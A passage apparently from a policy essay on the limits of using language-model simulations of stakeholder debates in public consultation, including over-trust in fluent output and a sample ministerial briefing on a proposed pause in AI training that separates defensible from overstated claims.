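Real stakeholders should also review the results. It is better to ask for their own objections before showing them the simulated list, because the list could influence their answers. Their corrections should appear next to the simulated claims, but they shouldn't have a veto, since a company that would move its training abroad has good reason to deny it.

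GovTech Singapore wants Echo to produce "sharper focus groups, not fewer conversations" with the public, but Pereira and Xing worry that organisations will cut back on interviews once a simulation seems good enough. A department can guard against this by setting the budget and dates for its real consultation before it runs the simulation.

### Trusting fluent text

In the CIA game, everyone who answered the survey agreed that their assistant "seemed accurate", but only one of the six players had asked an assistant for its sources and reasoning. That player had far more experience writing prompts than the others. The article about the game takes its definition of human-AI teaming from GPT-4o, which it credits in an endnote.

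Familiarity with a simulation can lead officials to trust it too much. The calm 20-minute exit in the evacuation study made officials willing to use the same simulation to explore a bomb threat. Li and colleagues recommend building trust this way, in small steps from what people can check. But the way a crowd walks out of a ceremony reveals little about how people would flee a bomb, and the researchers acknowledge that they never observed people under a real threat. Similarly, if a simulation reproduces how a company responded to a reporting rule, that gives officials no reason to trust what it predicts about a ban on the company's main business.

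Officials are less likely to be swayed too much by a simulated debate if they don't start with the transcript. Staff can give them a short list of claims, each with a source that a person has checked, and leave out any claim without one. If officials want to read a debate, they should get two in which the same role reaches opposite conclusions. In the invented example of the six-month ban, 12 of one model's 30 debates ended without majority support, so such a pair would be easy to find.

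### What a briefing on a pause could contain

The ban in that example would start on 1 March. Suppose that in several debates the simulated company started a run in February and argued that the ban did not apply to it. Lawyers then read the draft and found nothing about runs already under way. A briefing to a minister could properly contain these sentences:

> We ran 90 debates between simulated stakeholders, using three language models, to look for weaknesses in the proposed ban. They led us to a gap in the draft, which has no rule for training runs that begin before 1 March. Our lawyers have confirmed the gap. The debates are not evidence of what companies, Congress or the public think of the ban.

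The counts belong in an annex, with the three models listed separately. If a percentage appeared in the main text, a press office shortening the briefing would probably keep it and cut the caveats. The sentences below should not appear anywhere.

| Sentence | Why the briefing could not contain it |
|---|---|
| "Sixty per cent of stakeholders support the ban." | No stakeholder took part. The figure is 18 of 30 debates on one model, and the other two gave 17 and 90 per cent. |
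| "The ban has a 60 per cent chance of passing." | The debates counted the opinions of four agents, and Congress does not decide that way. |
| "AI companies will not halt voluntarily." | With no offers in 30 debates, even the model's own rate could be about 10 per cent. Real companies may differ. |
| "The safety researcher's evidence won the company over." | Support was almost as common, at 16 of 30, when the agents heard nobody else. |
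| "The ban would cost $40 billion." | The simulated economist gave the figure, and nobody has traced it to a source or a calculation. |
| "We consulted industry and independent experts." | The department spoke to neither. |
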